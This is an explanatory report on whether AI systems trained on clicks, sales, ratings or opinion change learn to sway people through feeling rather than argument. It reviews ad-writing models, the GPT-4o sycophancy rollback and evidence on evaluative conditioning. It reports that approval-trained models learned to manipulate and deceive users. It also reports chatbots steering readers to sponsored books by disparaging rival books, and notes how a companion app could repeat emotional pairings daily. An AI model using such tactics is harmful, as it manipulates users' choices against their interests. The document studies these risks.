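# Whether AI trained on human behaviour will learn to influence choices through feeling rather than argument

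## Outcome training and influence without argument

Many AI systems learn from how people respond to them, such as whether a reader clicks, a shopper buys, a user gives a thumbs-up or a voter's opinion shifts. Outcome training means training or selecting an AI system based on measured responses like these. The developer chooses the response to aim for but doesn't specify how the system should produce it.

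A retailer might reward a shopping assistant for completed purchases. When a shopper asks about a pushchair, the assistant can accurately describe its weight, brakes and faults. It can show the pushchair in photographs of happy families. It can joke with the shopper and compliment her until she is in a good mood before bringing up the pushchair. Or it can fill the screen with details about colours and cup-holders and put the price at the bottom, below the part she reads. If she buys, the reward is the same in all four cases, because a count of sales doesn't record why anyone bought.

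Something close to this already exists. *RELATE* (2026) describes a language model that writes advertising text and learns from a reward that includes the conversion rate, the share of viewers who go on to buy. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), by contrast, a shopping assistant practises in a simulated store and is rewarded when the product it recommends fits what the shopper needs. The assistant would get no reward for cheering up the shopper unless the product also fitted.

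### From a click to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning, the usual method. Developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses with a reward signal, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

The clearest commercial example comes from Meta. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Meta already had records of advertisers running the same ad with several wordings, keeping the image and target audience fixed, so the researchers could attribute differences in clicks to the wording. From these records, they paired better-performing texts with worse ones to train a reward model, a second model that scores how well people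 are likely to respond to a text. Training AdLlama requires a score for every new text it tries, and new texts have no click history, so the reward model provides the score.

The last step updates the language model so that it writes text with a high value of

reward-model score − β × KL − α × length.

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's choice of words has drifted from that of the reference model, which is the model before outcome training. The KL penalty discourages that drift, and β sets its weight. The researchers added a penalty for length, weighted by α, because the model tended to write ads that were too long. No term in the formula refers to how a text persuades, but the KL penalty indirectly favours whatever style of persuasion the reference model already had.

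Clicks are themselves a stand-in for purchases, which are what advertisers mostly want. As Jiang and colleagues explain, purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is a much noisier signal than the click rate.

A developer can also use a reward model without updating the language model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote at least twelve candidate replies at each turn of a political conversation, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This counts as outcome training too, because human responses still determine which words reach the user.

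### Opinions, ratings and behaviour

The responses that developers reward fall into three kinds, and evidence about one does not carry over automatically to the others.

Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded a change in stated opinion. People in the UK said how far they agreed with a political statement, talked with a model, and answered again. The researchers trained the reward model on more than 56,000 such conversations to predict the change.

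An *approval rating* is a judgement of the assistant or its reply. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably contributed, along with other changes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studied the same kind of reward with simulated users.

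*Behaviour* covers clicks, purchases and time spent, and it dominates in commerce. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that recommender systems have largely stopped using ratings because they were worse at predicting what users would do. They add that people come to like what they are used to doing, so a system that changes behaviour may also change the preferences it was supposed to serve.

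These differences might matter because someone answering an opinion question has to think about the issue at least a little, while someone rating a reply can reward it simply for being pleasant, and a click takes hardly any thought. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social reward hacking" for an AI system's use of social cues to win short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of the user's well-being. This definition covers approval and behaviour but not stated opinion, where the evidence looks rather different.

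### Argument and three other routes

Argument is influence that works by giving a person claims or reasons they can assess. The accurate description of the pushchair is an argument for or against buying it, and an inaccurate one would be too. This category is wider than "rational persuasion", which *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) limits to relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. The paper classes misrepresentation as manipulation. Both classifications are reasonable, but a system that lies needs a different remedy from one that plays on mood, since fact-checking detects only false claims.

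Non-argumentative influence reaches the choice by some other route. Three matter here.

**Pairing**, which psychologists call evaluative conditioning, is a change in liking for one thing caused by presenting it with something already liked or disliked. The pushchair is the conditioned stimulus, the initially neutral item, and the happy family is the unconditioned stimulus. De Houwer (2007), in *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning*, uses Coca-Cola's "have-a-Coke-and-a-smile" advertisements as his example, and insists that the term should name an effect, not the procedure of showing the brand beside smiling people. Seeing a brand repeatedly with nothing beside it can also raise liking, so the advertisements produce evaluative conditioning only if people like the brand more *because* of the smiles. A laboratory can separate the effect of pairing from that of repetition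 by showing two brands equally often, one with pleasant pictures and one with unpleasant ones, but a retailer who sees that an advertisement worked usually can't separate them.

**Mood induction** means putting someone in a mood unrelated to the choice they then make. For example, the assistant's jokes and compliments have nothing to do with pushchairs, and would work just as well before an offer of car insurance.

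**Attention displacement** changes what a person looks at or thinks about while deciding, without changing the facts they have. Putting the price at the bottom of the screen is a simple example. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instructed chatbots to steer readers towards eBooks randomly designated as "sponsored". The chatbots praised those books and gave many of the others short, flat descriptions. Readers chose a sponsored book more often when the chatbot neglected the others more. A flat description draws attention away from a book, but it also supplies fewer facts about it, so it is only partly attention displacement. The tactic most strongly linked to readers' choices was attaching caveats and warnings to the rival books, which are claims that a reader could have questioned, fair or not.

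Strictly, "affective conditioning" means pairing alone, but people also use it loosely for pairing, mood and attention together. The difference matters when someone cites a result about one as evidence about the others.

### Borderline cases

Arguments can appeal to feeling as well as thought. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes in relevant emotional information. For example, fear is a sensible response to learning that a pushchair's brakes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out a standard for such cases from the philosopher Robert Noggle. By this standard, a belief is faulty when it is false, an emotion when it does not suit the situation, and attention when too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice. This suggests a rough practical check, which is whether the same cue would work just as well for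 a worse product. Showing happy families would help sell a pushchair even if its brakes were bad, but an honest account of the brakes would not.

Vivid true stories mostly pass the check. The encyclopedia's example is a graphic picture of what texting while driving or smoking can do, which does not seem obviously manipulative even when the viewer learns nothing new. The picture makes a known and relevant danger easier to grasp. It would fail the check if the danger were tiny and the picture drew attention away from larger ones.

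Framing is a harder case. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. Both statements give the same facts, so any difference in their effect comes from where they direct attention. Defenders of framing reply that a surgeon has to state the number one way or the other. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a passenger on a packed train who can't avoid bumping people, and who uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door. An influence chosen for its effect isn't excused just because some influence is unavoidable. This objection applies especially to outcome training, because the reward would favour whichever frame sold more operations.

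An assistant's warm tone can also influence people without argument, much as dressing up for an interview does. Hardly anyone calls dressing up manipulation, although a good suit is weak evidence of character. An assistant that is equally friendly about every pushchair does not favour one over another, though it may make the customer more likely to buy one. If it is warm only about the expensive model, it is pairing that model with a good feeling.

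These cases show why "bypassing reason" is a poor definition of manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that taking someone's word for something and relying on a sound rule of thumb both bypass conscious deliberation, yet neither is normally manipulative. Calling an influence non-argumentative therefore describes how it works without settling whether it is wrong. European law uses its own test, which depends partly on the harm done. Most real replies also mix argument with other kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence on exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session, so it makes more sense to classify each tactic separately than to give the coach a single label.

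### How to read the numbers

Psychologists usually report the strength of an influence as an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. Suppose shoppers rate a pushchair from 1 to 9. Those who saw it with happy families average 5.5, those who saw it alone average 5.0, and the standard deviation is 2. Then *d* is 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.25. At that size, a random shopper who saw the families will rate the pushchair higher than a random shopper who saw it alone about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the families had no effect.

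Small samples slightly exaggerate *d*, and *g* corrects for this. With ten shoppers in each group, the *d* of 0.25 becomes a *g* of 0.24. With hundreds in each group, the two are nearly equal.

By convention, a standardized mean difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these labels arbitrary because an effect of 0.1 on suicide rates would matter a great deal. Gallardo‐Gómez, Richardson and Dwan (2024), in *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, recommend converting the difference back into familiar units. Here that gives half a point on a nine-point scale, which is easier to judge but doesn't measure how many more pushchairs the shop will sell.

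Salvi and colleagues found that 22.4% of readers chose a sponsored book when a search engine listed those books first, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot actively promoted them, a rise of 38.8 percentage points.

Two of the reported effects are easy to misread. Jiang and colleagues report that AdLlama raised click rates by 6.7% over a model that only imitated good ads. This is a relative rise: if 3% of viewers clicked on the imitating model's ads, about 3.2% would click on AdLlama's, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. When Hackenburg and colleagues report a persuasive effect of 10 percentage points, they mean that average agreement moved ten points along a 100-point scale, which does not imply that one person in ten changed sides.

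### Splitting the question

Whether outcome training leads to influence without argument involves three questions. Do pairing, mood and attention affect people's choices enough to matter? Would training on a given reward teach a system to use them? Have trained systems used them?

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and how far people changed their beliefs and actions. How often it used the tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed. A system can therefore use emotional tactics often with little effect, and a rarely used tactic may have a large effect.

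The bookshop experiment has a different limitation. Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to promote the sponsored books, so the results show what current models can do when instructed, but not what they would learn if trained with a reward for sales.

Studies that did optimise for a human response have had different results. Williams and Carroll found that models trained on simulated users' approval reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that selecting replies for opinion change made open-source models more persuasive and also made them state more checkable claims, which looks like a shift towards argument. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Much of the difference between the two studies may be due to rewarding approval in one and opinion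 change in the other.

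## How much pairing changes liking and choice

Psychologists have run experiments on pairing since the 1950s. Most of these experiments measure liking. Far fewer measure what people then choose, which is what a shopping assistant's reward would depend on.

### A pairing experiment, step by step

In *Classical Conditioning of Human 'Evaluative' Responses*, Levey and Martin (1975) asked ten volunteers to pick the two picture postcards they liked most and the two they disliked most. They then showed the volunteers neutral cards followed by liked or disliked ones. The volunteers' feelings about the neutral cards shifted somewhat towards their feelings about the cards that followed. Later experiments use more people and tighter controls but follow much the same design.

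The researcher asks participants to rate invented brand names, which nobody has memories of, from 1 to 9. Names that score near the middle, say 5.0, go into the experiment because their ratings can move in either direction.

Next the researcher picks pleasant and unpleasant pictures. A picture can only pass on a feeling that the viewer has about it, so it helps to test the pictures first. In *Shaping attitudes toward body-related cues via evaluative conditioning*, a 2026 study, the researchers predicted that people would come to like cues paired with average-weight bodies. They made no firm prediction for cues paired with obese bodies, partly because they had not separately tested the pictures first.

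Participants then watch a series of slides. Brand A appears with pleasant pictures, brand B with unpleasant ones and brand C with none, all equally often and in a mixed order. The researcher changes which brand goes with which pictures from one participant to the next, so that a catchy name can't produce the result by itself.

Finally, participants rate each brand again, this time with no picture beside it. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) argue that only a change in the item itself should count as evaluative conditioning. Someone who likes a pushchair while looking at it in a happy family photograph may just be enjoying the photograph. (A retailer paid by the sale has no reason to care, if the shopper buys while the photograph is still on the screen.)

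Suppose the final averages are 5.6 for brand A, 4.6 for brand B and 5.1 for brand C, with a standard deviation of 2. Brand C's small rise comes from repetition alone. The gap is 1.0 between A and B (*d* = 0.5) and 0.5 between A and C (*d* = 0.25). Both values of *d* are correct, but a retailer deciding whether to add pictures of happy families to a plain page needs the smaller one.

Recent experiments follow this outline. In *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, participants rated faces and toys before and after the pairings, and the researchers compared the changes in ratings with those for unpaired faces and toys. Pairing had a robust effect on the ratings.

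### The average across 214 studies

*Associative learning of likes and dislikes*, a 2001 review, reported significant effects with a large variety of stimuli and procedures. In *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010) found a mean effect of *d* = .52 across 214 studies (95% confidence interval .466 to .582), which is medium by the usual convention.

The interval is narrow because it describes the average effect; effects in individual studies vary much more. Hofmann and colleagues estimated that about 70% of the variance between studies reflected real differences in the size of the effect, and the rest was sampling error. If the studies were of similar size and their true effects followed a bell curve, the standard deviation of those effects would be roughly 0.36. Around two-thirds of experimental set-ups would then have a true effect between 0.16 and 0.88,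 and nearly one in five would have an effect below 0.2. Pairing therefore has a reliable effect on average, but the average is a fairly poor guide to the effect of any particular advertisement.

The average could also be too high, because experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published and so less likely to be included in a meta-analysis.

Participants may also have given the ratings they thought the experimenter wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment* (Page, 1969) re-examined a well-known experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables paired with pleasant or unpleasant spoken words and then rated the syllables. The ratings were more closely related to whether people had worked out what the experimenter wanted than to whether they had noticed the pairings. Shoppers have no experimenter to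 please, so any part of the .52 that comes from demand would disappear when people shop.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Hofmann and colleagues looked for features of the experiments that were associated with stronger effects. The studies they compared also differed in other ways, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies one feature at a time.

Pairing had a much stronger effect when people knew which items went together, which is called contingency awareness. Heycke, in a dissertation, describes this awareness as the most important statistical predictor in the meta-analysis. Psychologists still dispute whether pairing can work without it, and twelve laboratories have jointly tested one of the best-known claims that it can. Effects were also stronger when people could see the pleasant or unpleasant picture than when it flashed by too quickly to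 register. This is mildly reassuring, as it suggests that a user, or an auditor looking at the same screen, can see the most influential pairings.

Effects were also stronger when people reported their liking directly than on implicit measures, which infer liking from behaviour such as how fast someone sorts words and pictures. Pairing may mainly change considered opinions, or people may find it easier to give experimenters the answer they seem to want on a rating scale than in a speeded task, and this comparison alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

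Extinction, in which the researcher keeps showing the item without its partner, weakened the effect. A buyer who sees her pushchair in the hall every morning, with no radiant family around it, is going through something similar. However, other work suggests that acquired likes can persist. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* reports seven experiments with a related method, in which people's own responses were part of what they learned from. Extinction did little to reduce the effects. Self-reported liking did fall in the one experiment that tried to undo the learning by reversing the feeling attached to the source. If standard pairing behaves the same way, withdrawing a manipulative advertisement would leave some of its effect behind.

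According to Walther and colleagues, an experiment by Baeyens and others in 1992 found that the effect grew with each additional pairing and levelled off after about 20, and the 2010 meta-analysis found a similar pattern. A single advertisement supplies one pairing, while an assistant that someone talks to every day could supply 20 within a month. It is a separate question whether rewarding the assistant for the eventual sale would reinforce the first 19 at all.

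A pairing can have the opposite effect depending on what the viewer takes it to mean. Heycke describes work on health products shown with an illness, in which people rated a product better when it prevented an illness than when it caused the same one. Viewers may also reject what a pairing suggests. Someone who has used a medicine happily for years might see it beside a gloomy picture and dismiss the idea that it causes gloom, but they would have no such experience to draw on with an unfamiliar product. Prior exposure also slows the process, so a new brand should pick up feelings from its surroundings more readily than one people have seen many times.

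### How often a person would prefer the paired item

An effect size of .52 is hard to picture, but it converts into a statement about preferences if one is willing to make some assumptions. Suppose people like two brands equally at the start. One then appears with pleasant pictures and the other with unpleasant ones, and .52 is the resulting gap between them in standard deviations. Suppose also that ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread for both brands, and that how much someone likes one brand says nothing about how much she likes the other. The chance that she prefers the positively paired brand is then

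Φ(0.52 ÷ √2) ≈ 64%,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Out of 100 people, 64 would prefer the brand with the pleasant pictures and 36 the other. Running the ends of the confidence interval through the same formula gives 63% and 66%.

The last assumption is the weakest, because people who rate one brand generously often do the same for the other. This makes the difference between their two ratings vary less. If *r* is the correlation between the ratings, the formula becomes Φ(0.52 ÷ √(2(1 − *r*))), which gives 70% when *r* is 0.5. So "between six and seven times in ten" is a fair summary.

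That still compares a pleasant partner with an unpleasant one, a choice few retailers face. If each partner accounts for half of the gap, a brand with a pleasant partner has an advantage of 0.26 over a brand with no partner, and the preference for it falls to about 57%.

Shoppers rarely like two real products equally before any pairing. If they like a pushchair one standard deviation less than its rival on average, about 24% of them would prefer it without pairing, under the first set of assumptions. With an advantage of 0.26 standard deviations from pairing, about 30% would. If the rival leads by two standard deviations, the same advantage raises the share from 8% to 11%. Pairing changes the most preferences among people who were already nearly indifferent.

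### From liking to choice

The findings above concern ratings. The famous demonstration that pairing also changes what people take home is an experiment Gerald Gorn published in 1982. Participants saw slides of a coloured pen while hearing either music from the film *Grease*, which they were likely to enjoy, or Indian classical music, which Gorn expected them to dislike. They could then take a pen in the advertised colour or in another one. After a single pairing, those who had heard the *Grease* music were almost three times as likely to take the advertised pen as those who had heard the Indian music. Marketing textbooks adopted the result as proof that advertisers can condition preferences.

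It has not held up well. Kellaris and Cox published three attempts to reproduce it in *The Effects of Background Music in Advertising* (1989). In the first, 299 students looked at slides of a yellow pen for 60 seconds while listening to either Mozart or Milhaud. They rated Mozart 6.0 and Milhaud 1.4 on a seven-point scale. The students then took pens from a box of yellow and white ones. The two colours contained different inks, so the researchers could tell from the questionnaires who had taken which pen. Of the students who heard Mozart, 56% took a yellow pen, compared with 59% of those who heard Milhaud.

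Classical music may have been too weak to affect choice, so Kellaris and Cox ran another experiment with 171 students, using the Beatles' "Twist and Shout" and an Indian raga by Ravi Shankar. Half of the students followed Gorn's procedure, in which people who wanted different colours walked to opposite sides of the room. Overall, 56% took the advertised pen after the Beatles and 54% after the raga, a difference that chance could easily explain.

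In the remaining experiment, the researchers played no music. They described Gorn's set-up to 136 students, asked them to imagine the music and the slides, and told them to act as they would have done. Of those who imagined pleasant music, 64% picked the advertised pen, compared with 36% of those who imagined unpleasant music. People can evidently guess the expected result and behave accordingly, so a demand effect is a plausible explanation of Gorn's result.

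A demand effect isn't a complete explanation, though. When asked afterwards, only 29% of the students could state the hypothesis, and those who could were only slightly more likely than the rest to have acted in line with it. If Gorn's procedure creates a strong demand effect, it should also have shown up when Kellaris and Cox used that procedure with real music, but the gap there was about five percentage points, among just 88 students.

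Most other replications also found no effect. Kellaris and Cox cite an earlier attempt by Allen and Madden, who used humour instead of music and found none. Pitt and Abratt (1988), in *Music in Advertisements for Unmentionable Products*, found no effect on choices between products that people find embarrassing. FORRT's *The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two more recent papers. In 2014 Vermeulen and colleagues found no overall effect across three studies. In 2015 Vermeulen and Beukeboom tested people individually and found a weak effect for low-involvement products, which people buy without much thought, such as pens, but none for products they think harder about, such as pushchairs.

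Marsman, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian bird's eye view of 'Replications of important results'*, reanalysed the three studies from 2014 with methods that can weigh evidence for an effect against evidence for its absence. The results of two studies favoured no effect. Those of the third leaned towards an effect, but the estimate was very imprecise. Music might have accounted for between 1% and 27% of the variation in choices, which is a difference of 10 to 52 percentage points if the choices split roughly evenly. The measure is also a squared quantity that cannot fall below zero, so an interval that starts just above zero is weak evidence for an effect.

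In the two experiments where Kellaris and Cox played real music, a total of 242 people heard music they were meant to like and 228 heard music they were meant to dislike. Of the first group, 56.2% chose the advertised pen, compared with 57.0% of the second. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 10 points against the pleasant music to 8 points in its favour. If one minute of music changed liking as much as the average laboratory pairing does (.52), and people simply took whichever pen they liked more, about 57% would choose the advertised pen after pleasant music and about 43% after unpleasant music. That gap of nearly 15 points is outside the interval. Either one exposure changes liking by much less than .52, or much of the change in liking doesn't affect which pen people choose.

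These experiments don't rule out a difference of two or three percentage points. Reliably detecting a two-point difference would take about 9,800 people in each group, far more than any of them had. A difference that small might still be valuable to a large retailer, which gets that many visitors in an afternoon.

The pen experiments also did not test repeated pairing, since each participant had only one exposure. Kellaris and Cox acknowledge that other researchers had conditioned consumers' preferences under nearly ideal circumstances. Even those researchers were surprised that Gorn got such a large effect from such a weak treatment.

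### From the laboratory to a crowded feed

The same doubt applies to the whole field. Moran, Nudler and Bar-Anan (2023), in *Evaluative Conditioning*, reviewed decades of research and concluded that the relevance of pairing to everyday life is still one of the field's most important open questions. Sperlich (2024), in *A Dual-Force Perspective on Evaluative Conditioning*, says more bluntly that the effect rarely occurs in the real world, even though typical experiments consistently produce it. She suggests that the way psychologists design their experiments may be part of the reason.

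One difference is that laboratory participants don't have to pick out the pair themselves, because the two things appear together repeatedly on an otherwise empty screen. In a social media feed, a pushchair may share the screen with a smiling family, a news headline, a friend's holiday and an advertisement for another pushchair. A user who scrolls past may see the pushchair and the family without connecting them. Sperlich concludes that whether two things register as a pair depends on the person as well as on what is on the screen.

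Experiments also differ from everyday life in usually showing equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Everyday surroundings are mostly pleasant, as Sperlich points out, which tends to make negative information more noticeable and memorable. Levey and Martin found that disliked postcards had the stronger influence, but later experiments show hardly any such advantage, and Sperlich's evidence suggests that the artificial balance in those experiments helps explain why. If so, another picture of a happy family in a feed full of them would have less effect than the laboratory average implies, whereas an unpleasant picture beside a competitor's product might have more.

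Timing also inflates the laboratory figure. *When conflict influences liking* notes that pairing studies typically measure liking at the end of the session, after repeated pairings. The paper is about a related effect, the slight dislike that people develop for things that accompany a mental conflict, such as the word "red" printed in blue. That effect averaged *d* = .36 across the experiments, but reached .51 where people rated the items after meeting them repeatedly. Procedures that build up an effect before measuring it find larger effects, and a single message has no such build-up.

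For one message in a feed, .52 is best treated as a rough upper limit. It comes from repeated pairings of mostly unfamiliar items, shown to people who were paying attention and rated the items soon afterwards, with no competitors showing pleasant pictures of their own. A reasonable estimate is that one cheerful photograph beside a cheap, unfamiliar product shifts choices by a few percentage points at most. For an expensive product that people research before buying, the shift is probably close to zero.

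An AI system could still exceed this upper guide, because some laboratory set-ups have true effects well above the average and an AI system could recreate some of the conditions that seem to help. A companion app can repeat a pairing daily for months. It can also bring up a brand in a quiet one-to-one conversation, where nothing else competes for the user's attention. Levey and Martin had each volunteer choose the postcards they liked best, and an assistant that remembers a user's favourite places, jokes and people could make a similar selection without asking.

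## Whether pairing works on people who do not notice it

A shopper who notices that a pushchair is always shown with happy families can discount the families, complain about them or mention them to a researcher, but she can do none of this if the pairing influences her without her noticing. Pairing has its strongest effects on people who know which items went together. It may also have a weaker effect on everyone else, but much of the evidence for this comes from a single procedure.

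### The surveillance task

Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced the surveillance task in 2001. Participants play a security guard, watching words and pictures flash past on a screen and pressing a key whenever a target appears. While they look for the target, two unfamiliar Pokémon characters, neither of them a target, also appear from time to time. One always appears beside something pleasant, such as the word "terrific", and the other beside something unpleasant, such as "useless". Afterwards, participants repeatedly choose which of two images they prefer, then answer questions about what they noticed.

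Olson and Fazio found that people preferred the Pokémon that had been paired with pleasant items (*g* = 0.27), even after the researchers excluded participants who could describe the pairings. Other researchers have since used the task to try to reduce racial prejudice and heavy drinking.

In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) combined 23 earlier studies and found an average effect of 0.20. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which usually means that small studies with null results went unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.07, which was not significantly different from zero.

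The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories, one of them Olson's, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Olson and Fazio approved the design and suggested several changes, including less familiar Pokémon, so the replication was not exact. Participants watched 430 screens for 1.5 seconds each. Each Pokémon appeared with its partners 20 times, for 30 seconds in total, during a task of almost 11 minutes.

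### Four ways of deciding who noticed

The result depends on who counts as unaware. Olson and Fazio asked two open questions, such as whether anything seemed out of the ordinary. They classed people as aware only if they correctly described both pairings, so someone who wrote "one of the cartoons was always with nice things" would count as unaware. Moran and colleagues used this criterion and three others that made it harder to count as unaware.

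| To count as aware, a participant had to… | Share classed as aware | Effect (*g*) in the unaware | Effect (*g*) in the aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| describe both pairings correctly (original criterion) | 8% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| mention any systematic pairing | 31% | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| say yes when asked directly whether such pairings occurred | 48% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| say yes and identify which Pokémon was which | 27% | 0.05 | 0.37 |

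Among participants who were unaware of the pairing, only the effect of 0.12 differed significantly from zero. These effect sizes describe how strongly each person preferred one Pokémon to the other. If preferences follow a bell curve, 0.12 means that about 55 people in 100 would prefer the one paired with pleasant items. An effect of 0.05 gives about 52 in 100, and the 0.37 in the last row gives about 64.

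Of the people who said yes to the direct question, 44% could not then identify the two Pokémon with any confidence, so some may just have been agreeing with the experimenter.

Only one of the four estimates for unaware people was significantly different from zero, but the four did not differ significantly from one another. The estimates of 0.12 and 0.05 are close together, and each has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the first is just far enough from zero to count as significant and the second is not. The four groups also consist largely of the same people, so any difference between the estimates has to come from the minority who count as unaware under one criterion but not another.

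Olson and Fazio, in a reply printed with the paper, called the outcome "an unqualified replication". The effect had appeared under their criterion, and nothing showed that the choice of criterion mattered. They added that 11 of the 12 laboratories found a difference in the predicted direction under their criterion, and between 9 and 11 did under the others. (If there were no effect at all, 9 or more out of 12 would happen about 7% of the time.)

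Their co-authors were more cautious. The largest of the four estimates was less than half the original study's. Finding no significant differences between the criteria also does not show that they are equivalent. A laboratory would need 547 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12, and 8,723 for one of 0.03.

### The people who half noticed

Seven of the co-authors reanalysed the data in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022). They first checked whether the four criteria for awareness agreed with one another. Anyone who meets a demanding criterion should also meet the easier ones, but by their count, nearly half of the participants broke this pattern. The share of people who mentioned any systematic pairing also ranged from 15% in one laboratory to 74% in another, which is hard to explain if the question measures awareness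 well.

They then split the participants into three groups. The effect was 0.31 among the 110 fully aware people, who had described both pairings. It was 0.36 among the 333 partly aware people, who had mentioned only one pairing, mixed up the two Pokémon, or said that things went together without saying whether those things were pleasant. It was 0.05 among the remaining 1,007, who had mentioned no pairing, with an interval that included zero.

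Olson and Fazio's criterion counts both the second and third groups as "unaware". Weighted by group size, their effects of 0.36 and 0.05 average about 0.13, almost exactly the effect found under that criterion. Around 70% of the effect among supposedly unaware people therefore comes from the quarter of them who had noticed something.

Kurdi and colleagues also ran Bayesian analyses, which combine the data with a starting assumption (a prior) to give a probability for each possible size of effect. They used three priors: a neutral one, one based on the earlier average of 0.20, and one based on the corrected figure of 0.07. They treated anything below 0.1 standard deviations as no effect. Under the original criterion, the chance that the effect was that small was 23% with the neutral prior and still 12% with the prior most favourable to unaware learning. Under the other three criteria, the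 chance was 93% to 96% with the neutral prior. The results from those three criteria are good evidence against an effect above 0.1, but they cannot distinguish an effect of 0.05 from none.

The strictest test excluded everyone whom any of the four criteria classed as aware. The effect in the remaining 665 people was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.10. How strongly this supports "no effect" depends on which alternative it is compared with. Against a hypothesis that allows for large effects, the data favoured no effect by about 23 to 1. A reviewer asked for a comparison with the small effects realistically expected here, and the ratio fell to 1.6 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

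### Noticing, remembering and guessing

All four criteria rely on questions asked at the end of the experiment. Participants who noticed a pairing therefore count as unaware if they forgot it, didn't think it was unusual, or didn't mention it because they wanted to leave.

Research on fear has the same difficulty. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, Mertens and Engelhard (2020) examined 41 studies in which researchers paired a picture or sound with something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, and tried to hide the connection. They found no convincing evidence that people learned the fear without awareness, and studies with better methods were less likely to report such learning. In one experiment, a strict definition of awareness classed eight out of ten participants as "unaware", while a looser one classed four out of ten that way.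 Mertens and Engelhard also explain how an unreliable awareness test produces false evidence of unaware learning. If researchers keep only the people with the lowest scores, the group will include some who knew about the pairing but scored badly by chance, and those people will still show the effect.

Other researchers have tried to stop people from noticing the pairing by flashing the images very briefly, showing them away from the centre of vision or giving participants a demanding second task. According to Kurdi and colleagues, these studies have largely failed to find any effect of pairing.

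*A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* uses a newer method that tests memory for each item as people judge it. Participants saw faces paired with pleasant or unpleasant pictures. If they felt they remembered which kind of picture went with a face, they used one set of buttons to report it. Otherwise, they used another set to report how they felt about the face. In the third experiment, people who felt they remembered were right 77% of the time. When they felt they did not, their feelings about the face matched the picture 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. If this holds over weeks as well as minutes, an advertisement should lose its influence as the shopper forgets what was in it.

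One version of the task let people say they had an intuition, as a middle option between remembering and guessing. The ratings of people who chose this option shifted towards the picture, while the ratings of people who said they were guessing did not. A similar version had unclear results for intuitions, so the finding needs repeating. But it fits the familiar experience of a shopper who feels that one pushchair is nicer and can't say why.

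### The best case for unnoticed learning

Defenders of unaware learning reasonably object that participants can pass many of these tests without remembering the pairing. Suppose a participant has come to like a face because it was shown with a pleasant picture, which she has since forgotten. When the researcher asks what kind of picture it was, the participant may answer "pleasant" simply because she likes the face. The researcher then records a correct memory and misclassifies a real case of learning without memory. *Dissociating Contingency Awareness and Conditioned Attitudes* used a simulation to show that this strongly biases such tests towards the conclusion that pairing requires awareness.

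The paper's solution was to compare two groups. Both reported the picture's pleasantness if they remembered it. If they did not, one group reported their feelings about the face and the other reported the opposite. Memory pushes both groups' answers in the same direction and feelings push them in opposite directions, so a statistical model can estimate each separately. Studies using this method have found a small effect of pairing without memory. However, later work showed that the model's estimate of memory changes with how certain people want to be before saying they remember, so some of this effect may come from cautious people with a faint memory.

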